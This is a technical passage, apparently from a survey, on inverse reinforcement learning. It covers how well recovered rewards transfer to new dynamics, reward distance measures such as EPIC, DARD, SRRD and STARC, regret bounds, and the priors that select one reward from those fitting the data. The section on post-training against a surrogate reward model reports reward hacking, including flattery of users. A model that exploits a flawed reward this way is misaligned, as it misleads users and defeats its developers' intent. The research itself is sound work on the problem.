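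When transitions are random, two states must be able to follow the same one, and the actions must also change how likely each is to come next. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which we can again call home and work, and a reward of 1 for being at work. Whatever the agent does, it is at home on the next step with probability 0.75. It has no reason to prefer either action, so a reward of −1 for being at work explains its behavior equally well.

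The exact requirement for a noisy agent is that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. The same condition allows a reward to be identified using two discount factors. Cao and colleagues also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for action-independent rewards, generalizing the result for AIRL.

Fu and colleagues also claimed a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds when the true reward depends only on the state and the learned one has the form r(s,a). The claim is too strong as stated, because the shaped R(s,a,s′) in the first table depends on the next state and still transfers to any dynamics.

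AIRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which is false in the running example because only staying at work is rewarded. A noisy agent's behavior would reveal the mistake, since under any state-only reward an MCE agent moves from home exactly as often as it stays at work, but the observed probabilities are 0.67 and 0.84. An optimal agent's behavior would not reveal it, because a reward for being at work fits that behavior. In this case, that reward also gives the right policy in the swapped variant. But if the true reward were the pay-as-seen one, the best policy in the swapped variant would be to remain at home, and the state-only reward would wrongly send the agent to work.

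### Experiments with adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one state gave a reward of 1, and reported that it could recover the true reward. They then changed the environment after training, for instance by altering a maze or disabling some of a simulated four-legged robot's legs. State-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behavior, while methods that ignored shaping failed. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, did about as well as AIRL when the environment stayed the same, but its fully trained classifier gives every step a probability of 0.5, so it provides no reward to reuse.

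Several later studies found that AIRL transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is caused by the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not by the framework. They replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They claim that, as γ approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if P − I has rank |S| − 1.

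Since P is usually unknown, they model each of its rows as a probability distribution drawn uniformly at random. They use random matrix theory to prove that in large environments, P − I then has one singular value of zero, while the rest are close to 1. The condition therefore holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave similar results, although wide barriers in a maze moved some singular values away from 1.

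However, the condition does not guarantee transfer. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, P − I has rank 1, as required for two states, but a reward with the wrong sign fits perfectly. P averages over the actions, which discards the differences between them that make the reward identifiable. The proof also assumes that two rewards with the same optimal actions have Q-functions that differ only by a function of the state, which is true of noisy policies but not of optimal ones.

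Zhang and colleagues give practical advice that does not depend on this theorem. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, which uses only fresh data from the current policy, because reusing old data makes the updates more variable. They recommend training the new policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data efficiently. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer between mazes and to robots with disabled or lengthened legs.

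### How different the training environments must be

A second environment can replace the state-only assumption. Under the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from two noisy experts, and the reward then transfers to any dynamics. But the observer must know both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second expert to their example to show what can go wrong with limited data.

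In the second world, the agent is at home on the next step with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β if it is already at home and presses the first of its two buttons. Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition. With β = 0.01, an expert that likes work presses the first button at home 49.8 percent of the time, and one that dislikes work presses it 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need about 200,000 visits to tell the two experts apart reliably. With fewer visits, the observer could easily learn a reward with the wrong sign.

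Suppose an agent uses that reward in a third world, where it can either stay at home or go to work, and can never leave work. Starting from home, its true return, including the bonus for randomness, is 5.9 instead of 15.5. Starting from work, it loses nothing. The average loss is 4.81. (The paper's formula for this world has the two states the wrong way round, but its figures match this version.)

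To measure how much two environments differ, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use angles. In each environment, the changes to r(s,a) that leave a noisy agent's behavior the same form a flat subspace. The two subspaces always share one direction, the constant shift. The smallest angle between them in the remaining directions is called the second principal angle, θ₂, and the rank condition only requires it to be above zero. If both experts' policies come within ε̂ of the best possible return under the learned reward, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

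ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are positive numbers that depend on the environments and the bonus for randomness. The original and swapped versions of the two-state world are about 56 degrees apart. The two training worlds in the example, with β = 0.01, are only 0.4 degrees apart. If η and σ were equal in both cases, the bound would be about 22,000 times larger for the second pair.

The bound is better at describing how transfer depends on the angle than at predicting actual losses. With the usual entropy bonus, its constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). For the original and swapped worlds with λ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and an equal chance of starting in either state, the bound shows only that the loss is at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ times ε̂. No realistic amount of data would make this useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their constants tend to be large and describe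 the worst case. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential growth.

Their experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability β. Two experts shared a reward, but one faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to a million, with ten repetitions. They tested the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two training environments, and the learned reward was closer to the true one and transferred better to both new grids.

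### Small changes after learning from one expert

With a single noisy expert and no restriction on r(s,a), exact transfer is impossible to guarantee even for arbitrarily small changes in the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that approximate transfer is still possible, with a loss of at most

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²(θ_max)

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. The angle shrinks to zero as the new transition probabilities approach the old ones. The bound is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it allows for a small loss and requires D to be finite, whereas those theorems allow rewards of any size. The bound applies only to experts noisy enough to take every action sometimes.

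The shaped reward that failed in the swapped variant can still work under other changes in dynamics. Suppose the buttons keep their original effects but moving from home sometimes fails. If attempts succeed at least 79 percent of the time, the optimal policy under the learned r(s,a) is still to go to work and stay there. At lower success rates, the agent leaves work to collect the reward of 9 for each new attempt.

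## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A learned reward is rarely exactly right, so researchers need a way to measure how wrong it is. They usually train a policy on the learned reward and check how much true reward the policy receives. This takes a lot of computation, a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward, and a good result applies only to the environment where the policy was tested. Measuring the distance between the two rewards directly would avoid these problems.

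Subtracting one reward from the other gives misleading distances. In the two-state world, the true reward and the shaped reward differ by 9, 1 and 10 on three of the four actions, so their distance, the square root of the summed squares, is 13.5. The true reward and the pay-as-seen reward differ by 1 on a single action, so their distance is 1. Yet the shaped reward ranks every policy correctly, while the pay-as-seen reward wrongly ranks the shuttler above the procrastinator. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for staying at work are only 0.02 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

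### A distance worked out by hand

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoid both problems. The first step replaces each reward with a standard form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The second step divides each standard form by its size, which removes differences in scale. The third step measures the distance between the results.

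One way to obtain a standard form uses the value function V of a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random:

c(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)) − V(s)

Value-adjusted levelling (VAL), introduced by Skalse and colleagues, averages the reward over next states, which removes S'-redistribution. It also adjusts the reward using the value function V. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), and these changes in V exactly cancel the shaping terms in R.

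Under the true reward, an agent that chooses at random has a value of 2.25 at home and 2.75 at work. Under the shaped reward the values are 2.25 and −7.25, and under the pay-as-seen reward both are 5. For staying at work, the true reward gives 1 + 0.9 × 2.75 − 2.75 = 0.725, and the shaped reward gives 0 − 0.9 × 7.25 + 7.25 = 0.725.

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both | Pay-as-seen reward | Its standard form |
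|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.5 |
| home | move | 0 | 9 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.5 |
| work | stay | 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.5 |
| work | move | 0 | −10 | −0.725 | 0 | −0.5 |

The true and shaped rewards are therefore at distance 0. To compare the true reward with the pay-as-seen one, we divide each standard form by its size. The true reward's standard form has size 1.07, so it becomes −0.21, 0.21, 0.68 and −0.68. The pay-as-seen reward's has size 1, so it stays the same. The distance between the two is 0.48. The largest possible distance is 2, between a reward and its negative.

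### EPIC

The first distance of this kind was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted a distance that did not depend on the dynamics, because people may use a learned reward where the dynamics are different or unknown. Their standard form therefore uses averages over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently:

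C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

If R contains a shaping term, the potentials of s and s′ also cancel here. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance ranges from 0 when the standard forms are perfectly correlated to 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated, and multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change it.

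EPIC also counts transitions that are impossible in the original world, so it can distinguish the two ways of writing the shaped reward. If all eight combinations of state, action and next state have equal weight, the shaped R(s,a,s′) is at distance 0 from the true reward and the shaped r(s,a) is at distance 0.67. Only the shaped R(s,a,s′) leads to the right policy in the swapped variant.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards A and B, then following π_B loses at most

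16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

in return under A, where ‖R_A‖ is the size of reward A and D is the EPIC distance. K measures coverage. At every time step, each transition must be at most K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics that meet this condition, but it is loose. In the two-state world, uniform coverage gives K = 8, so the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖ and D is 1,280. No policy can lose more than 10 there, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.02.

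In practice EPIC can predict regret better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in which a simulated point must go around a wall, then trained new policies on those rewards, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances here use a mixture of random and expert behavior for coverage, and returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
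|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. A researcher who looked only at those policies would have missed how poor the rewards were.

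The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behavior rarely reaches that spot, so when it was used as coverage, Mirage was 0.02 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards.

### Transitions that are impossible or missing from the data

A learned reward can take arbitrary values on transitions that never occurred in training, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. EPIC averages these values into the result. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, to avoid most of them. DARD draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

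C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a task of steering between bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. In the first task, one test reward was a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC. For the robot arm, policies earned 33 when trained on a reward learned from comparisons and 82 when trained on one fitted by regression. Under EPIC, however, the first reward was slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ordered the two correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, but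 the gap was too small to indicate how much worse policies trained on the first would be.

DARD can fail when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also point out that its last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ is a successor of s′ and may not be a possible successor of S′.

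Missing data cause a similar problem even when the transitions are possible. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for such data. Its standard form adds to R(s,a,s′) the expected value of

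γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, respectively, and S₅ and S₆ are states that follow S₁ and S₂. S₃ and S₄ are the starting and next states across the whole sample. In the first five terms, the second state can always follow the first, so the data are likely to contain such transitions. The last two terms cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain.

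If only transitions of the less natural kind are missing, the shaping left over is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. These are upper limits, so SRRD isn't necessarily more accurate in any given case. In simulations on 20 × 20 grids, SRRD required fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC to identify shaped versions of the same reward. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC was barely better than comparing the raw rewards.

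Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward came from, by comparing it with rewards of known origin. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II as rewards, its accuracy was 76.5 percent, against 67.4 percent for EPIC. But identifying agents is a different task from predicting regret. The main experiments also omit STARC distances, which take more computation because they need a value function.

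### Bounding regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues ask for two guarantees. A distance d is "sound" if a small distance is enough to keep regret low. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under the two rewards. Whenever the second reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, the true loss from switching to π₂ must satisfy

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

for some constant U that doesn't depend on the rewards. The distance is "complete" if the reverse also holds, so that some such pair of policies always loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, for a positive constant L. Completeness matters because without it a large distance might be a false alarm.

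They proved that every STARC distance has both properties in its own environment, and that any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance only by a factor between two fixed constants. This is because, if each reward is a slope across the region of possible policies, a STARC distance measures the angle between the two uphill directions, up to such constants. That angle also determines how badly ranking policies by one reward can go wrong under the other.

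The pay-as-seen reward illustrates what the definition counts as regret. Suppose an agent starts at home and leaves on one step in ten, then stays at work. This policy has a true return of 4.7 and shuttling has a true return of 0, but the two have the same return under the pay-as-seen reward. An agent guided by that reward could therefore switch to shuttling and lose 4.7 out of a possible range of 9, even though both rewards have the same optimal policy. For somebody who only wants that optimal policy, a distance of 0.48 is too pessimistic. Lazzati and Metelli's loss for planning in a known environment is 0 for this pair of rewards.

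EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret. The shaped r(s,a) is at an EPIC distance of 0.67 from the true reward, but both rank policies in the same order in the original world. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero.

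EPIC's upper bound is also too weak for soundness, because it scales with the size of the reward and not with the range of returns that policies can achieve. For example, we can add 1,000 to both the true reward and its negative for pressing "stay" at home and arriving at work, which never happens in the original world. The two rewards still rank all policies there in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 2. With uniform coverage, their EPIC distance is only 0.0015, because the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation. The bound still holds only because the 1,000 also makes ‖R_A‖ very large.

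STARC's stronger guarantees hold for only one set of dynamics at a time. The shaped r(s,a) is at distance 0 from the true reward in the original world and 1.56 in the swapped variant. A user who knows the new dynamics, or can sample from them, can compute the distance there, but a user who can do neither has to use something like EPIC.

To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the VAL distance used in the example above. Measuring sizes and distances by summed absolute values instead of squares raised the VAL correlation to 0.873. Some other choices did much worse, including a variant of EPIC that relied on the largest single difference and had a correlation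 of 0.052.

Large environments require estimates from samples, and these were much less accurate. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when the correct answer is 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but 0.90 is too far from 0 to be used to certify that a reward is safe.

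### When the reference reward is missing or wrong

Researchers now routinely use EPIC to score learned rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to grade predicted rewards in a benchmark. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to show that fine-tuning brought vision-language reward models closer to the true reward. Both papers had a true reward to compare with, which is rare outside benchmarks.

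Human rankings can take its place. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the number of trajectory pairs that a person and a reward rank the same way minus the number they rank differently, all divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It can also compare distributions over trajectories. For the optimal agent, the procrastinator and the shuttler, the true and pay-as-seen rewards agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is 1/3. Shaping doesn't affect it if everything ranked has the same distribution of starting states. In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked rewards that produced good policies 41 percent more often when they had access to the coefficient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because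 training policies in its environments would take too much compute. The result depends on which trajectories people rank, so a reward like Mirage could still score well.

Closeness to a reference reward may also fail to predict how well training goes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which language models write reward functions as code and revise them after seeing the trained policies. Its introduction points out that a reward can match the designer's intent and still be hard to optimize. For example, a robot rewarded only for completing its task may get too little feedback to learn efficiently. Shaping can help, but EPIC ignores shaping, so two rewards can be at distance 0 even when one is easier to learn from than the other.

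The reference reward can also be wrong. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. A scripted policy that hopped backward scored about as well. A learned reward at distance 0 from this reference would encourage the same behavior.

### Low error on the data, high regret

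Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions still allow high regret. They also showed that penalizing departures from a reference policy, as RLHF does, doesn't remove the problem.

The two-state world shows how both halves can be true. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives too much for staying at home. An agent at home prefers to stay there forever only if the learned reward for staying is more than 0.9 per step, because going to work is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the agent stays at home in a fraction q of the data, a mistake this large adds at least 0.9q to the average absolute error, so an average error below 0.9q rules it out. But if staying at home makes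 up one step in 10,000, a learned reward of 2 for it produces an average error of 0.0002 and a regret of 9.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze the same failure in language models. In their setup, the base model gives a bad answer with a small probability. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the reward model gives bad answers a positive score. If that score is 1 and the probability of a bad answer is 0.1 percent, the mean squared error is only 0.004. But training on this reward model with a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96 percent of answers become bad.

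They prove that the regret, including the KL penalty, is at most

(1/2λ) × coverage factor × Var(h − r)

where h is the true reward, r is the learned one, and the variance is over the answers that people have labeled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability in the labeled data, taken over all rewards on the straight line from r to h. In the example, training makes bad answers 957 times as likely as in the base model's own output, so a small variance there offers little protection. K in the EPIC bound plays the same role.

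Labeling more of the base model's answers is a slow way to find rare bad ones. Suppose there are 100 bad answers, each of which appears on average once in 100,000 samples. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample each answer in proportion to the highest probability it could reach after training on any reward near the current one. Under their assumptions, labeling about 1,500 of these samples would find all 100 with 95 percent probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the reward model with such labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current reward model, which developers typically can't verify.

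A developer who can't collect new labels can choose the policy more cautiously. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for error in the learned reward. The greedy policy's guarantee requires data that cover every policy that learning might produce. The pessimistic policy's guarantee requires much less coverage, but it also requires an upper limit, set in advance, on how badly the family of reward functions might fit the true reward. A worst-case limit can be too crude to be useful.

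## Assumptions and priors that pick one reward

An algorithm that returns a single reward needs some rule for picking it from the equivalence class, even if its designers didn't choose that rule deliberately. The rule can determine what an agent does in a new environment.

### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. To apply it, we must define separation and limit the size of rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the separation. Suppose an optimal agent in the two-state world moves from home and stays at work, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let the margin in each state be the return the agent would lose by taking the other action once.

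- Maximizing the sum of the two margins gives a reward of 1 for staying at work and −1 for everything else. This is the true reward, doubled and shifted.
- Maximizing the smaller of the two margins gives 1 for both observed actions and −1 for the other two. This is the pay-as-seen reward, doubled and shifted.

In the swapped variant, the first reward sends the agent to work and the second keeps it at home. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider margin maximization justified mainly for imitation, where any reward in the class is sufficient if it makes the observed policy strictly best.

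### Penalties and features

Other methods penalize large rewards or assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Each reward in the table exactly reproduces the behavior of the MCE agent with λ = 1. The last column gives the best plan from home in the swapped variant.

| Rule | home, stay | home, move | work, stay | work, move | Swapped variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | go to work |
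| The same, with no positive rewards | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | remain at home |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.25 | −0.22 | 0.75 | −0.28 | go to work |
| Features: being at work, moving | 0 | −0.5 | 1.06 | 0.56 | go to work |
| Features: moving from home, moving from work | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | remain at home |

A penalty on absolute values favors rewards with many zeros, and here it recovers the true reward, which has three zeros. But an engineer who expresses goals as negative rewards might reasonably use the same penalty and also rule out positive rewards. This yields the true reward shaped with V⋆, which fails in the swapped variant.

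The last two rows show that a perfect fit doesn't confirm a choice of features. Behavior supplies two equations, so two weights can usually satisfy them even when the features are wrong. Economists face the same problem when they set one action's utility to zero, as do users of adversarial IRL when they assume the reward depends only on the state.

### Bayesian priors

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each reward and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data under that reward. Two rewards in the same equivalence class always have the same likelihood, so

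P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = P(r₁) / P(r₂)

The data can change the total probability of the class but not how that probability is divided within it.

Suppose the prior for each of the four rewards is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited demonstrations by the MCE agent in the original world, the posterior mean is the reward with the smallest sum of squares in the table. The posterior still gives a probability of 12 percent to rewards whose optimal policy is wrong in the swapped variant. If the prior standard deviation were 10, that probability would be 83 percent.

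A completely flat prior over all rewards does not avoid the choice. The class is unbounded, so a flat prior leaves a posterior that cannot sum to 1. A common alternative is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that this can favor some policies over others. In the two-state world the effect is large:

| Optimal policy | Share of rewards between −1 and 1 |
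|---|---|
| Go to work and stay there | 34% |
| Go home and stay there | 34% |
| Keep moving between the two | 29% |
| Stay in either state | 3% |

Staying put in both states is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are nearly equal, which is rare under this prior. An observer with little data would therefore strongly doubt that a demonstrator wants to stay put.

### What maximum entropy selects

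The principle of maximum entropy selects a model of behavior, not a reward, though researchers sometimes present it as a solution to the ambiguity. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), for example, cites it as a way to obtain a unique solution.

The maximum causal entropy (MCE) principle picks the most random policy that matches the observed averages of some chosen features. For example, if an observer knows only that an agent spends 80 percent of its time at work, the principle picks the most random of the many policies that would produce this figure. The chosen policy is the MCE policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

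Whether the weights are unique depends on the features. If no change in the weights amounts to potential shaping, the weights are unique, but only because the reward is restricted to those features. If each state-action pair has its own weight, the true reward, the shaped reward and log π all give any set of demonstrations the same likelihood, so maximizing the likelihood cannot distinguish them.

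### Starting points, optimizers and neural networks

The training procedure can also determine which reward is selected. Suppose an algorithm adjusts the four rewards by gradient ascent on the likelihood. The likelihood is constant along the unidentified directions, so its gradient has no component along them, and that part of the reward stays at its starting value. If all four rewards start at zero and training reaches a perfect fit, the result is the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares. From any other starting point, the result is the member closest to that point.

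This exact result requires plain gradient steps and a separate parameter for each reward. Optimizers that rescale the step for each parameter, such as Adam, can drift along the unidentified directions. In a neural network, changing one weight alters the rewards of many states at once, so the architecture and initial weights influence which reward training finds. For example, reward models built on Llama and on Gemma kept differences that came from their starting models, even after training on the same comparisons.

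### Rewards that rarely change or have few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, turn two explicit assumptions into optimization problems. They study MCE agents in tasks with a deadline and rewards that may change over time. In these tasks, the observed policy leaves one value free for each state at every step before the deadline. They choose these values to minimize some measure of the resulting rewards' complexity.

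The first measure is the number of times the reward changes. The algorithm starts at the deadline and works backward, extending a stretch of time for as long as one constant reward can explain it. It then begins a new stretch. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The argument requires that the reward chosen for a later stretch never makes an earlier one harder to explain. This is true because applying the same potential shaping at every step of the earlier stretch can absorb any difference in the values at its end. (Their own proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would itself introduce a change.)

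The theorem guarantees the simplest explanation, which need not be the true one. If a person's preferences changed six times but five changes would explain the behavior, the algorithm would report at most five.

The second measure, used when the features are unknown, is the number of features. The method puts the rewards for each time step in a separate column of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can produce all the columns. Minimizing rank is hard, so the method instead minimizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to give a low-rank matrix. Shehab and colleagues do not prove that this recovers the true features.

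They tested both methods on a 5 × 5 grid with tasks lasting 50 steps. In the first experiment, the true reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with a million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. A smaller dataset is consistent with more policies, and the algorithm returns the simplest reward that fits any of them.

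In the second experiment, the agent's rewards for being at home and near water varied over time. The researchers learned rewards from the exact policy, then used them to plan in two grids, one with added walls and one with "sticky" squares that were hard to leave. The table shows how well each resulting policy predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward. The figures are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

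| Reward or policy | Added walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank method came close to the true reward, while in the grid with walls both alternatives did worse than copying the old policy. But the true reward had exactly two features, which suited the method's low-rank assumption, and maximum entropy IRL had to assume, falsely, that the reward was constant. The experiment shows that a correct assumption helps, but it doesn't test what happens when the low-rank assumption is wrong.

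### The Google Maps study

Barnes and colleagues worked with a road network of 200 million states. They used three kinds of reward model: a weighted sum of road features, a small neural network, and a separate parameter for every road segment. The choices that pick one reward are easy to see here:

- No road can have a positive reward.
- Training starts from costs based on travel time and hand-tuned penalties, for example for U-turns and unpaved roads.
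- The parameters for individual segments start at zero, with a penalty on their absolute values.

The 16 to 24 percent improvement is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveler took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. The test trips came from the same two-week period as the training trips but from different dates.

This is good evidence that the learned costs predict routes, including for trips outside the training data, but much weaker evidence that they are travelers' true costs. Suppose we add a small amount to the cost of every road into a neighborhood and subtract the same amount from every road out. A route that passes through enters as often as it leaves, so its total doesn't change. Every route that starts outside and ends inside enters once more than it leaves, so all such routes become worse by the same amount.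 As long as no cost falls below zero, the best route between any two places stays the same. This is potential shaping without discounting, and no test based on matching routes could detect it. It would matter if a planner used the costs to predict which destination people would choose, or whether they would use a new road.

The comparison of algorithms supports the same conclusion. In nine test cities, three behavioral models with the same type of reward model matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 percent of driving routes, so the scores hardly distinguish them even though they interpret the same trips differently.

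Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect true preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the algorithm corrected for the error by giving the gated segment a large positive adjustment. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some routes may reflect its advice as well as the travelers' tastes.

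### Keeping the whole set

An algorithm can instead return the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, trace the idea to Ng and Russell, and credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues with the explicit definition and the first bound on the data needed to estimate the set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

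H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for S states, A actions and H steps, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. In a large environment, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the data required. When the observer has only recorded data, researchers have aimed for two sets instead, one inside the feasible set and one that contains it, according to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024).

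Imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. If the demonstrators together cover enough different behavior, the set can identify the optimal policy even when none of them is close to optimal. But a constant reward satisfies every limit no matter how many demonstrators there are, so the method still needs another rule to exclude such rewards.

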